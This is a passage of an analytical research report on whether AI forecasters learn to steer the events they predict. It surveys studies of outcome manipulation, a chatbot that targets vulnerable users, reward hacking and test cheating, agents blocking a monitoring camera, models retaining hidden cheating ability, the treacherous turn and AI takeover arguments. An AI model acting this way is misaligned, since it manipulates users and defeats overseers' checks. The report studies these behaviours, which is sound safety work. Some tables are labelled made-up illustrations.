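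The experimenters varied one other quantity, the immediate effect of cooperating on reward, which was a loss of half a point, no change, or a gain of half a point. This did not vary the answerer's influence over the next reward, because cooperation raised that reward by a full point at every setting. A graded version would keep the immediate loss at half a point and let cooperation raise the next reward by α. Cooperation would then increase reward in the long run only for α above 0.5.

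Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the game after each round. A learner's cooperation then benefits whichever rival plays that copy next, so an outer loop that compares scores no longer favours the cooperator. Subtracting the group's average works similarly when several forecasts share one outcome. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of 10 with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

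Researchers have since proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models, but the proposal includes no results. Unlike the training methods that Krueger and colleagues tested, a finished language model has to be told what counts as reward. If a prompt does that, a cooperative answer may only imitate how people in the training text talk about the game. Fine-tuning the model with a reward for the present round alone would give clearer evidence, because cooperation would then go against what the fine-tuning rewards. Even so, a model whose training text included the 2020 paper might recognise the test.

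### An apparent threshold at 60% accuracy

Another result from Krueger and colleagues looks like a threshold. In a simulated news service, a small neural network predicts which type of article each visitor will click and puts that type at the top of the page. Showing an article to one type of visitor raises that group's interest in similar articles, and visitors who like what they see come back more often. The network can therefore score better by predicting well or by ending up with visitors who are easy to predict.

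Over 20 trials, population-based training made the networks accurate sooner and also changed the audience faster. Typically, only one type of visitor remained after a few hundred steps. When the researchers sorted the results by accuracy, networks trained this way had changed their audience less than the others at low accuracy, and more only above about 60%. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors respond to the incentive.

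That may be right, but accuracy is a poor measure of skill in this setting. An audience of one type is easier to predict, so a network that has shifted its audience a long way will tend to score above 60% for that reason alone. Testing every network on the same fixed audience would separate skill from the effects of steering. Context swapping, which had worked in the simpler tests, did not work here.

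### Forecasts that a decision-maker never checks

Krueger and colleagues' learners make later rounds easier. Hudson studied forecasts that influence the event they describe by influencing someone's decision. In the earlier example, where the chances were 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B, a lone forecaster gained by understating the chance under A, because nobody scored the forecast for the rejected action.

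Hudson's main theorem is that zero-sum competition between forecasters removes this incentive. The proof relies on every forecaster having an expected score of exactly zero in equilibrium. If any forecaster could raise their expected score above zero by changing a forecast, it would not be an equilibrium.

Suppose both forecasters claim that the chance under A is only 0.2. The decision-maker picks B, and since both are honest about B, both expect zero. If one of them instead reports the true 0.5 for A, the decision-maker believes the higher figure and picks A. Under the Brier score, the honest forecaster then expects −0.25 and the other −0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 at the other's expense. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both claim 0.7 for B, the decision-maker picks B. Either forecaster can then switch to the true 0.25 and gain about 0.20, because the other's claim keeps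 B in first place.

Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can give this guarantee. Hudson infers that developers are very unlikely to get this guarantee by accident. Group-average training on shared outcomes is nearly an exception, because it uses a zero-sum score only to reduce noise.

The guarantee depends on how the decision-maker handles disagreement. Ignoring all but the most favourable forecast may be hard to stick to. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to raise the average enough to get an action chosen when the others have made it look worse than it is. Hudson also considers a rule that picks an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there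 is one. This rule makes honesty optimal for every action, but the slightest error in anyone's forecast makes the choice more or less random.

The experiment is small, with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers that describe the context. A neural network with random weights sets the true probabilities, and a predictor learns them under the log score. The decision-maker chooses at random, but is more likely to choose actions that look better. Each training update accounts for how the forecasts change the decision, so the predictor deliberately gets the full incentive to influence it. Hudson chose this as the simplest way to produce the behaviour in a toy setting.

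With no safeguard, forecasts for the chosen actions improved the most, because the predictor steered the decision-maker towards actions that were easy to predict. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. Hudson attributes the drop to a feedback loop. The worse the forecast for an action, the more the predictor gains by steering the decision-maker away from it, and the less it gains by correcting the forecast. Outcome-shaping can therefore accelerate partway through training even if leverage stays the same.

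Hudson tried two forms of zero-sum training. In one, the predictor competed with an identical copy of its own forecasts. In the other, it competed with a slightly different forecast that Hudson got from the same network by randomly switching off parts of it. In both, the predictor stayed honest enough that accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

A further experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Removing the incentive, by no longer counting the effect on the decision, reduced the steering. Competition between two different forecasts reduced it faster and further, so removing the incentive had left some of it in place. Hudson suspects that competition helped because it led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. If so, the steering persisted because a false forecast that deters the decision-maker from an action goes uncorrected when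 the action isn't tried. A researcher who lowers leverage in steps could see the same persistence and mistake it for a lasting change in the model's aims.

Hudson compared training with and without the incentive, so the experiment can't show how the effect changes between those two levels. Varying the decision-maker's randomness would have been a convenient way to test intermediate levels. The decision-maker follows a softmax rule, in which a temperature setting controls how strongly it favors better-looking actions. The table gives new calculations for the two-action example, in which the forecaster understates the chance under A as 0.2.

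| Temperature | Chance of choosing A, honest forecast | Chance of choosing A, false forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 38% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.7% |

Moving to language models would take many more decision problems. A commenter in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, an online discussion of this work, suggests having an older model write the problems and simple AI decision-makers respond to the forecasts, all mixed into pretraining. The commenter also worries that a model might learn to be honest only in problems of that kind.

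In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman simulated a trader whose outside holdings pay out according to a benchmark calculated from market prices, which its own trades can move. The trader learned to accept losses on those trades because moving the benchmark made the holdings worth more. A forecaster who can influence an event likewise accepts some error to make the event more predictable. Unlike the forecaster, however, the trader profits from a higher or lower benchmark and earns nothing for accuracy.

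### When only a few users can be manipulated

The closest thing to a dose-response study in a language model concerns user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

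In one setting, the chatbot plays a therapist to people tempted by gambling, drink or theft. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage these temptations. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement, while the rest gave higher ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions of their character, encourage their harmful plans and treat everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares.

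The share of vulnerable users is a poor measure of the model's influence, so this result isn't good evidence that a tiny amount of influence has a large effect. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anybody else. A model that can't tell users apart gains from harmful replies only if more than half of users are vulnerable, while a model that can tell them apart gains at any share above zero. The 2% is therefore how often the model meets a vulnerable user, and its influence over that user is as large as it would be if everyone were vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to read and unread forecasts when a cue lets the model tell them apart.

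The selection of examples can also raise the share of conversations with vulnerable users well above 2%. If all of those conversations landed in the best-rated sixteenth, they would make up 32% of the good examples (this report's calculation).

Hiding the cues made the chatbot's targeting of vulnerable users less precise but didn't prevent it. Vulnerable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

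Averaging over all users would have hidden most of this. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to change its behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In another, a chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, which a test for lying alone would have missed.

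Another setting from Williams and colleagues is closer to outcome-shaping. Users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, then decide, and their later ratings depend partly on what they did. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead, so it raised its score by changing what users did. But the researchers varied the share of vulnerable users only in the therapy setting, not in this one, which is their best example of outcome-shaping. The chatbot makes no forecast in either setting, so it has no chance to score well through honest, accurate prediction instead of influence.

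Repeated feedback can have a similar effect without training. Pan, Jones and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a language model repeatedly revised its posts after seeing how much engagement earlier ones got, both engagement and toxicity rose. The number of cycles is a kind of dose, but the model's weights never changed, so the study can't show what a model would learn from training. Users can also influence models. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious ratings from ordinary users is enough to make a model repeat false information to everyone.

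All the users in these experiments were simulated, except in the work on that last direction of influence, which addresses a different question. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with real people, who faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds. After each round, they learned what an AI system had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had earned. The system's prediction policy stayed fixed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices moved towards the predictions. The system therefore influenced people passively, without any training. Researchers running a graded experiment with human readers would need a fixed forecaster as a control, or they might mistake a change in the audience for an improvement in the model.

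### How far ahead the reward looks

Training can also vary how much credit an action gets for its later effects. *MONA* (2025) introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that trains an agent to optimize over only the next few steps while an overseer who looks further ahead approves or disapproves of each action. In one test on a small grid, the agent should push one box into a hole. If it blocks a monitoring camera with another box, it can score twice.

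*MONA* plots the agent's behaviour against the horizon, the number of steps over which training optimises. Without the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. It therefore behaved well at short horizons partly because it was incompetent. A weak forecaster with little leverage could look safe for the same reason, so researchers should measure skill and steering separately at every level of leverage.

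This work also contains the nearest thing to a published prediction of a dose-response curve. The overseer's approval can depend entirely on advance judgement of what the agent ought to do, or it can depend on what actually happened. The more it depends on results, the more the agent gains by tampering with them, until training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the conjecture as safety declining consistently as approval depends more on results, which could mean either a gentle slope or a sudden drop.

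Heath set out to measure how often agents hack in setups between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA with ideal approval. In the data released with the original work, agents hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with ideal approval. Heath tried approval with added noise, approval with deliberate errors, and approval from models that had learned to predict good and bad outcomes. The agents did not hack under any of the learned versions. But these were pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The best of them did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. The agents had barely learned to push the box, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence of how hacking changes between the two extremes.

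### More capable models and more serious gaming

The best-known evidence for sudden change concerns capability. In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents slightly wrong rewards and made the agents more capable, for example by enlarging their networks or training them for longer. In some cases, past a certain level of capability, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly and their performance on the intended goal dropped sharply. This supports the threshold view to the extent that it shows a weaker agent can give little warning of what a stronger one will do with the same reward. But it doesn't show what would happen if the same agent gained more leverage. The agents were also small networks trained from scratch.

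Later work on language models has more often found gradual increases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested five models from different developers on text games and found that hacking increased steadily with the difficulty of the game for most models and games. Difficulty is a different variable from those in the earlier experiments, and it may affect hacking because a model that can't win honestly has more to gain from cheating. The models had finished training, so these results describe when models hack, not how they learn to.

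In 2024, Denison and colleagues studied how a model learns to game its tasks by training a language model on a series of gameable ones. The tasks allowed increasingly sophisticated and serious gaming, from flattery to the model altering its own reward. Williams and colleagues describe the result as a progression towards severe tampering that needed a carefully built series of tasks and appeared only very rarely. The design has a weakness for a graded experiment. A single model goes through all the tasks and carries its habits along, so its behaviour at the last stage doesn't show how a fresh model would have behaved there.

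That rarity is now a poor guide to current systems. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that had been through reinforcement learning hacked substantially more often than comparable models on identical tasks. The paper also cites 2025 work in which training on low-stakes hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

Whether a model learns to exploit a loophole can depend on its earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight models on arithmetic puzzles that they could cheat on, and only two learned to cheat. More models learned to cheat when they were first fine-tuned on examples that included some cheating. The experimenters then varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total number of examples and the training budget fixed. In all three small models tested, cheating began earlier when the share was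 larger, and a 5% share led to the slowest onset and the lowest peak.

This is a dose-response experiment with separate copies and a fixed budget, though the dose is prior exposure to cheating rather than leverage. The logistic model from the previous section predicts an effect in the same direction, since a behaviour that starts out more common needs less reward to take over. In experiments on graded leverage, two laboratories with the same simulator and the same α could therefore find quite different curves only because one starting model had seen more cheating.

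The table compares the experiments by what they varied.

| Experiment | What varied | Levels | Shape | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, prediction and prisoner's dilemma | Selection among learners | None, or populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 | Steering almost absent without selection, common in large populations | Influence always at its maximum |
| Krueger and colleagues, news service | Selection, with results sorted by accuracy | With and without selection | Extra steering only above about 60% accuracy | Steering itself raises accuracy |
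| Hudson | Incentive to steer a decision | With and without | Steering builds up during training and only partly fades afterwards | No levels in between |
| Williams and colleagues | Share of vulnerable users | Several, including 2%, 10% and 100% | Targeting already present at 2% | Full influence over each vulnerable user; no forecasts |
| Pan, Jones and colleagues | Cycles of feedback | Repeated cycles | Toxicity rises with engagement | No training |
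| *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* | Rounds of exposure to predictions | 5 | Accuracy rises from 50.7% to 59.2% | The people adapt, not the AI system |
| *MONA* | Steps over which training optimises | Several | Longer horizons allow both skill and hacking | Small grid world |
| Heath | Source and quality of approval | 6 training set-ups | No hacking under learned approval | Far too little training |
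| Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt | Capability | Several | Abrupt in some cases | Leverage not varied |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Difficulty of the task | Several | Steady increase for most models | No training |
| Denison and colleagues | How sophisticated and serious the available gaming is | A series of tasks | Severe tampering very rare | One model carries habits between tasks |
| *Countdown-Code* | Share of cheating examples seen beforehand | Several, including 5% | Earlier onset at higher shares | Dose is exposure, not leverage |

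## What would a smooth or a sudden curve show about superintelligent oracles?

A graded experiment would test present-day models in a simulator where researchers set how much influence the models have over outcomes. A superintelligent oracle would be far more capable, and nobody would have set its influence. To apply the results to such an oracle, we have to assume that a model treats real readers as it treats simulated ones, that it uses influence it finds for itself as it uses influence researchers gave it, and that the trend seen in the experiment continues in much more capable models.

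### From the dial to an oracle

The assumption about readers is the easiest to check. Researchers could publish the model's forecasts on harmless questions, such as how many of 100 volunteers will pick a red card over a blue one, and compare them with the forecasts it gives when the volunteers are simulated.

Leverage that a model has to find for itself is harder to study. On the linear dial, every report affects the event, so the model can't miss its influence. An oracle in use might instead have to discover that a certain phrase in its explanations frightens depositors. If a small model tries such a phrase once in a million rollouts, only about 10% of training runs with 100,000 rollouts will contain it. That rises to 63% for a larger model that tries it once in 100,000 rollouts, and to nearly 100% for one that tries it once in 10,000. Discovery therefore seems sudden, even though the tendency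 to try the phrase grows by the same factor of ten each time. A smooth curve over α can't rule out this kind of jump, because it describes what happens once a model has the leverage.

Designers can also be wrong about how much leverage an AI has. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had acted on systems outside their test.

No report on the linear dial can move the chance of an event by more than α, or ten percentage points at α = 0.1, however capable the answerer is. An answerer that only maximises its Brier score would move it much less. For leverage up to one half, its largest shift across all baselines is α²/(2(1 − α)), or about 0.6 of a percentage point at α = 0.1 (a new calculation). Under these conditions, a superintelligent oracle is no more dangerous than a smaller model that maximises its score perfectly. A superintelligent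 oracle could do more harm only if it had more leverage than its designers thought, or if it chose its reports for some purpose other than the score, and the dial tests neither possibility.

### What a smooth curve would be good for

The continuity view would gain direct support if small models began to shape outcomes at low leverage and did so a little more at each step. Weak systems would then be showing a mild form of the behaviour people fear from strong ones. In the comments on his post, Barak describes AI development as a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. He doesn't expect alignment to succeed by default, but he does expect misaligned tendencies to change gradually from one model to the next, so that researchers could observe them long before superintelligence.

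Developers could use such a curve to set limits. If they decided that no forecast should move any event by more than one percentage point, the formula above would allow a Brier-scored answerer a leverage of up to 0.13. They could then train on live questions about the weather and leave out those about what a chief executive will say on an earnings call. They would also have to allow for growth in readership. If a larger audience raises a forecaster's leverage from 0.2 to 0.4, the largest shift rises from 2.5 percentage points to 13, even if the model stays the same.

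A smooth record would also make it informative if a later model did not shape outcomes. If three generations of models did so at α = 0.3 and the fourth, trained the same way, did not, researchers would have a reason to ask why. The fourth model might be more honest, or it might have recognised the test.

### The treacherous turn

The threshold reply rests on that last possibility. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines researchers who test an AI in a sandbox and grow more confident as it gets smarter. A long record of smarter cars and drones causing fewer accidents supports their confidence. They release the AI, and it turns on them. Bostrom summarizes the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In what he calls a *treacherous turn*, an AI cooperates while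 it is weak, then begins to pursue its own goals "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

A deceptive oracle would produce whatever curve the researchers found reassuring, which could well be a gentle slope rather than a flat curve. At α = 0.4, training rewards a report of 0.80 over an honest 0.60, so perfect honesty might look odd to them.

Bostrom also gives a version without any deceit. An AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful and make money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal better. Similarly, an oracle could score well for years by forecasting bank runs carefully, then come to understand depositors well enough to write an explanation that made a run certain. Researchers who had tested it only on numerical answers would have seen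 nothing wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the simulator itself. Researchers could make a weaker AI believe that it has a decisive advantage and train it not to take it, but that AI would be "dumb enough to be fooled", and it would be looking at "fake weapons instead of real weapons". At α = 1, an answerer has complete control over a simulated bank. To apply the result to a real bank and a smarter system, researchers must rely on what they call "an untested theory of how minds change between the Before and the After". They compare this to the position of physicists before relativity. Newton's mechanics had passed a thousand tests, with only small discrepancies, such as an error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, to hint at a problem. Its predictions would still have been wrong near the speed of light.

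The comparison is a fair warning about extrapolation, though it doesn't show whether leverage is a similar case. It also suggests researchers should closely examine small misfits. If the logistic curve described 95 copies well and five badly, those five might matter more than the good average fit.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a co-worker, Bob, who is made a mock dictator. Barak replies that there would be many Bobs, and each generation would get more real responsibility than the last, from an intern's work up to running a province. The first real betrayal would be a surprise only if every earlier Bob had hidden its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Many copies of each Bob would also be running at once, and some would probably get caught.

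A commenter describes a way it could still happen, in which every scheming AI above capability level X can avoid detection, but AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, which may be poor guides to the ones that avoid detection. If a method seems to remove scheming just below X, researchers can't tell whether it worked or made the model slightly better at hiding. Barak agrees that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but thinks work on current models can still teach us something, even if it's that the problem gets worse with scale.

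Another commenter shows how a smooth cause can produce a sudden act. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts only when the estimate passes some level. A cautious company might try to expose it early by making it overestimate its chances by five points. If the AI acts at 23%, the trick exposes it when its real chance is 18%, but if it acts only at 99%, its real chance is already 94%, which is too late to help. In the graded experiment, test questions that overstate α work the same way and have the same weakness. A model that shapes outcomes whenever this improves its score will respond to the false figure, but one that waits for near-certainty won't.

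*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the one great leap from Before to After can be broken into many small ones. Developers would train an AI that they can trust with research tasks of moderate length. That AI would help build and check a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next. The effort spent on checking would grow with the capability being checked. For oracles, this would mean testing each generation with slightly more leverage than the last, with the previous generation helping to look for outcome-shaping.

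Checking is the weak point. A commenter on that post observes that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, where automatic checks can at least catch it, and asks who will check whether a change to an AI makes it more trustworthy or only better at evading oversight. A leverage experiment has the same problem. Researchers know b and can measure every distortion inside the simulator, but outside it they mostly can't do either, and an honest forecast of 0.8 looks the same as a shaped one. Small steps also don't remove the danger of the last one. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

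Good behaviour may conceal an ability to cheat. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with a flawed automatic marker. They regularly asked it whether sample solutions were correct, whether the marker would accept them and how a wrong one might pass. The model could answer these questions well about 40 training steps before it began to cheat regularly. When they switched to an accurate marker, cheating fell from 40% of attempts to 3%, but the model answered the questions as well as before. When they brought the flawed marker back, the model was cheating regularly again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

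This result gives both sides some support. The model behaved well under the accurate marker while keeping everything it needed to cheat, as the threshold view warns. But the researchers could also see the knowledge building up before the behaviour appeared, in a model that was not superintelligent. In a leverage experiment, researchers could ask the model at each step how depositors would react to various figures and which figure would score best. An honest forecaster of bank runs could also answer the first question, so only the second points towards outcome-shaping. A deceptive model could deliberately answer both badly. Beigi and colleagues found traces of the knowledge needed to cheat in their model's internal activity, which would be harder to fake, although their model had no evident reason to fake anything.

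### What a sudden curve would show

A sudden curve would support the threshold view less than it seems to. The scoring rule or the amount of training can produce a steep rise, so researchers would have to rule out both before attributing it to the model. Even then, they would have found a threshold in leverage at one level of capability, whereas the threshold view is about danger that doesn't appear in weak systems. If a small model starts to shape outcomes abruptly at α = 0.3, the danger has appeared in a weak system, where researchers can study it.

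Evidence that small models shape no outcomes at any leverage, while a larger model trained in the same way shapes them strongly, would support the threshold view. An experiment on a single model can't show this because it doesn't compare models of different sizes.

A sudden curve would still matter to anyone who runs a forecasting service. With a smooth curve, a developer who slightly underestimates a model's leverage gets slightly more outcome-shaping than expected. If the curve instead jumps at 0.3, a developer who thinks the leverage is 0.25 when it is really 0.35 could expect almost no outcome-shaping and get the maximum. A sensible limit on leverage would then be well below the jump, and the margin would depend on how accurately people can measure leverage outside a simulator.

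### Varying leverage and size together

Studies of how related misbehaviour changes with capability have had mixed results. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, saw abrupt shifts in some of their small agents. Beigi and colleagues trained language models of three sizes with the flawed marker. The models cheated in 8% of attempts at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion, a pattern the researchers describe as "threshold-like".

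Three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold, and the results are consistent with a gradual rise in cheating. Each doubling of size multiplies the odds of cheating by about 2.9 between the two smaller models and by about 2.0 between the two larger ones (calculated for this report). The growth slows slightly, and most of the apparent jump comes from the wide gap in size between the two smaller models.

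Two other projects found no such rise with model size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak automatic judge gave models credit for meeting a list of criteria. At the start, a panel of stronger judges rejected about 39% of the newly awarded credit, and this share climbed by about 25 percentage points during training at all three model sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, among models that worked with images and text, larger ones hacked less, though a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked in 11.9% of cases under the best conditions. Bigger models therefore don't always exploit their scores more, and an experimenter can't assume that outcome-shaping will rise or fall with size.

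Comparing models from different developers wouldn't help. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that such comparisons mix up the effects of size with those of training, prompting and architecture. It cites two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which exploited a benchmark at rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. They differ in reinforcement learning rather than size, so training alone may explain a gap that could be mistaken for a difference in capability.

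A better design would train copies of several model sizes from one family at every level of leverage, and test whether the *onset*, the leverage at which half of all reports are shaped, moves predictably with size. The logistic formula predicts the onset from the training penalty β, the gain from shaping Δ and the starting share of shaped reports s₀, which researchers can measure for a large model without training it. They can fit the formula to the small models, record the onset it predicts for the large one, and only then train the large model to check the prediction.

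In the made-up results below, β/Δ is 0.05, shaping carries no fixed penalty, and each fourfold increase in size multiplies the starting odds of a shaped report by 2.7. The first five numbers in each row are the shares of reports that are shaped after training.

| Parameters | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 0.35 |
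| 2 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 0.30 |
| 8 billion | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 32 billion | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 0.20 |

The full table shows the onset falling by a steady 0.05 with each increase in size, which would be good evidence for continuity within the range tested. A researcher who compared only the smallest and largest models at α = 0.2 would see shaping rise from 5% to 50% and might report a capability threshold. The continuity wouldn't be comforting, though, because if the line continued, the onset would reach zero at about 8 trillion parameters, and half of such a model's reports would be shaped before it had any training on live questions.

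Now suppose another laboratory makes the same predictions and gets these results:

| Parameters | Predicted onset | Observed onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 billion | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 32 billion | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The small models showed no sign of this. With the same penalty and starting rate, an onset of 0.04 means that the largest model gained about five times as much from shaping as the formula assumed. The simulator's designers can calculate the most that a reported number could gain. If the model gained more than that, it must have found leverage they didn't know about. Otherwise, it must have learned in a way the formula leaves out, perhaps by working out its influence for itself instead of repeating whatever had scored well. Either would be a sudden change with capability, and much better evidence for the threshold view than a jump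 along the dial.

To test whether models find leverage they weren't told about, researchers could let simulated depositors react to the model's written explanation as well as its number, without mentioning this in the prompt, and record the size at which models begin to use it. Since discovery can appear sudden even when the underlying tendency grows smoothly, they should also estimate how often each model, before training, writes the kind of explanation that sways depositors.

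Experiments on small models have already predicted a related behaviour in larger ones. *SimHack* fitted a simple simulation to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when 4-billion-parameter models would begin to hack programming tasks. For eight training recipes not used in the fitting, its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But it predicted the number of training steps before hacking began, not the level of leverage, and both sizes faced the same loopholes in the same set of tasks. The method would not cover a larger model that found a new loophole. The full dataset took 325 runs and about 9,000 hours on graphics processors, so a university laboratory could run a leverage-by-size experiment with small models.

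The choice of measure can decide whether extrapolation works. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents on two video games and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computing power. An Elo score, which ranks agents against each other as in chess, was much more predictable than the average points they earned. In one game, the best model size didn't rise steadily with computing power, even though overall performance did. In a leverage experiment, researchers might find that log odds extrapolate well and average reports badly, so they should compare several measures on the small models before choosing one.

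Size is also only a proxy for capability, so researchers should measure how accurately each model forecasts at α = 0 and how well it can tell a test from real use, and plot the onset against those measures too. If the onset moved abruptly when models began to recognise the simulator, that would be close to what Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares, describe. However, a model that deceived successfully would still pass the test, and no model in the laboratory's size range would be superintelligent.

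### Oracles with no reason to steer

Some designers hope to avoid the curve by removing the incentive. The best-developed proposal is the Scientist AI, from the research organisation LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and propose to build a system with a great deal of intelligence but very little of the other two. An *estimator* gives probabilities, and a separate *generator* proposes hypotheses for the estimator to judge.

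The training is meant to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no update to the estimator depends on what its answers bring about. Developers ask what the chance of an event would be if the system output some figure q, for many values of q, instead of scoring a published forecast against the event it influenced. The system can then model its influence without gaining anything from using it. Developers can observe only what happened after one of the figures, however, and Fornasiere and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make sure the answers to these hypothetical questions are accurate.

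*AI Safety* (2026), an outside discussion of the design, claims that it removes the incentives of the Predictor (another name for the estimator) to manipulate people or acquire influence. A graded experiment could test that claim. Because the training data don't depend on the system's own answers, researchers would train the system once and test it at every α. Its reports should change with leverage only where the accurate answer does. On the linear dial the accurate answer is always b, so the expected curve is flat.

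A flat result would mainly show that the builders had followed the design. This is worth checking because ordinary engineering choices can reintroduce an incentive to steer events. For example, Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release, since that would favour versions that steer events. Researchers could build a second system that deliberately breaks this rule. If its curve rose while the original's stayed flat, the flat curve would be evidence that the builders had followed the design. If both were flat, the test was probably too weak to detect steering.

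Neither a smooth nor a sudden curve would show that the system had no goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". An honest predictor and an agent whose goal is long-run accuracy could give the same answers in every test.

Bengio and colleagues answer with a probability argument. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with a safety check screening its answers, it would cause a particular harm with a probability above a set threshold. They argue that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and that Predictors of this kind are very rare among those that fit the data equally well. The chance that training produces one is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training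 error and C is how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the theorem, and the argument that C is small depends on training having no signal that points towards harm.

The experiment can't measure probabilities that small. If 30 separately trained copies all behaved honestly, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous copies is below about 10%. A flat curve would therefore support the premise that training doesn't push towards steering, but the claim that dangerous copies are rare would still depend on the theory. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or interactions between Predictors, so an oracle with a flat curve could still cause harm in those ways.

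When several forecasts would each prove accurate, the Scaffold (LawZero's name for the separate program outside the Predictor) chooses among them. Bengio and colleagues would let it pick the safest forecast, which is 10% for the bank with accurate forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest choosing without regard to consequences, such as by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. The natural reading is that this means 60%, the most uncertain of the three, which would make a run on the bank six times as likely as the 10% forecast would.

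Under the safer rule, the whole system shapes outcomes on purpose, so a test of its published answers would not give a flat curve. Researchers would have to test the Predictor alone for a flat curve, then check that the whole system influences events only as far as its written rule allows.
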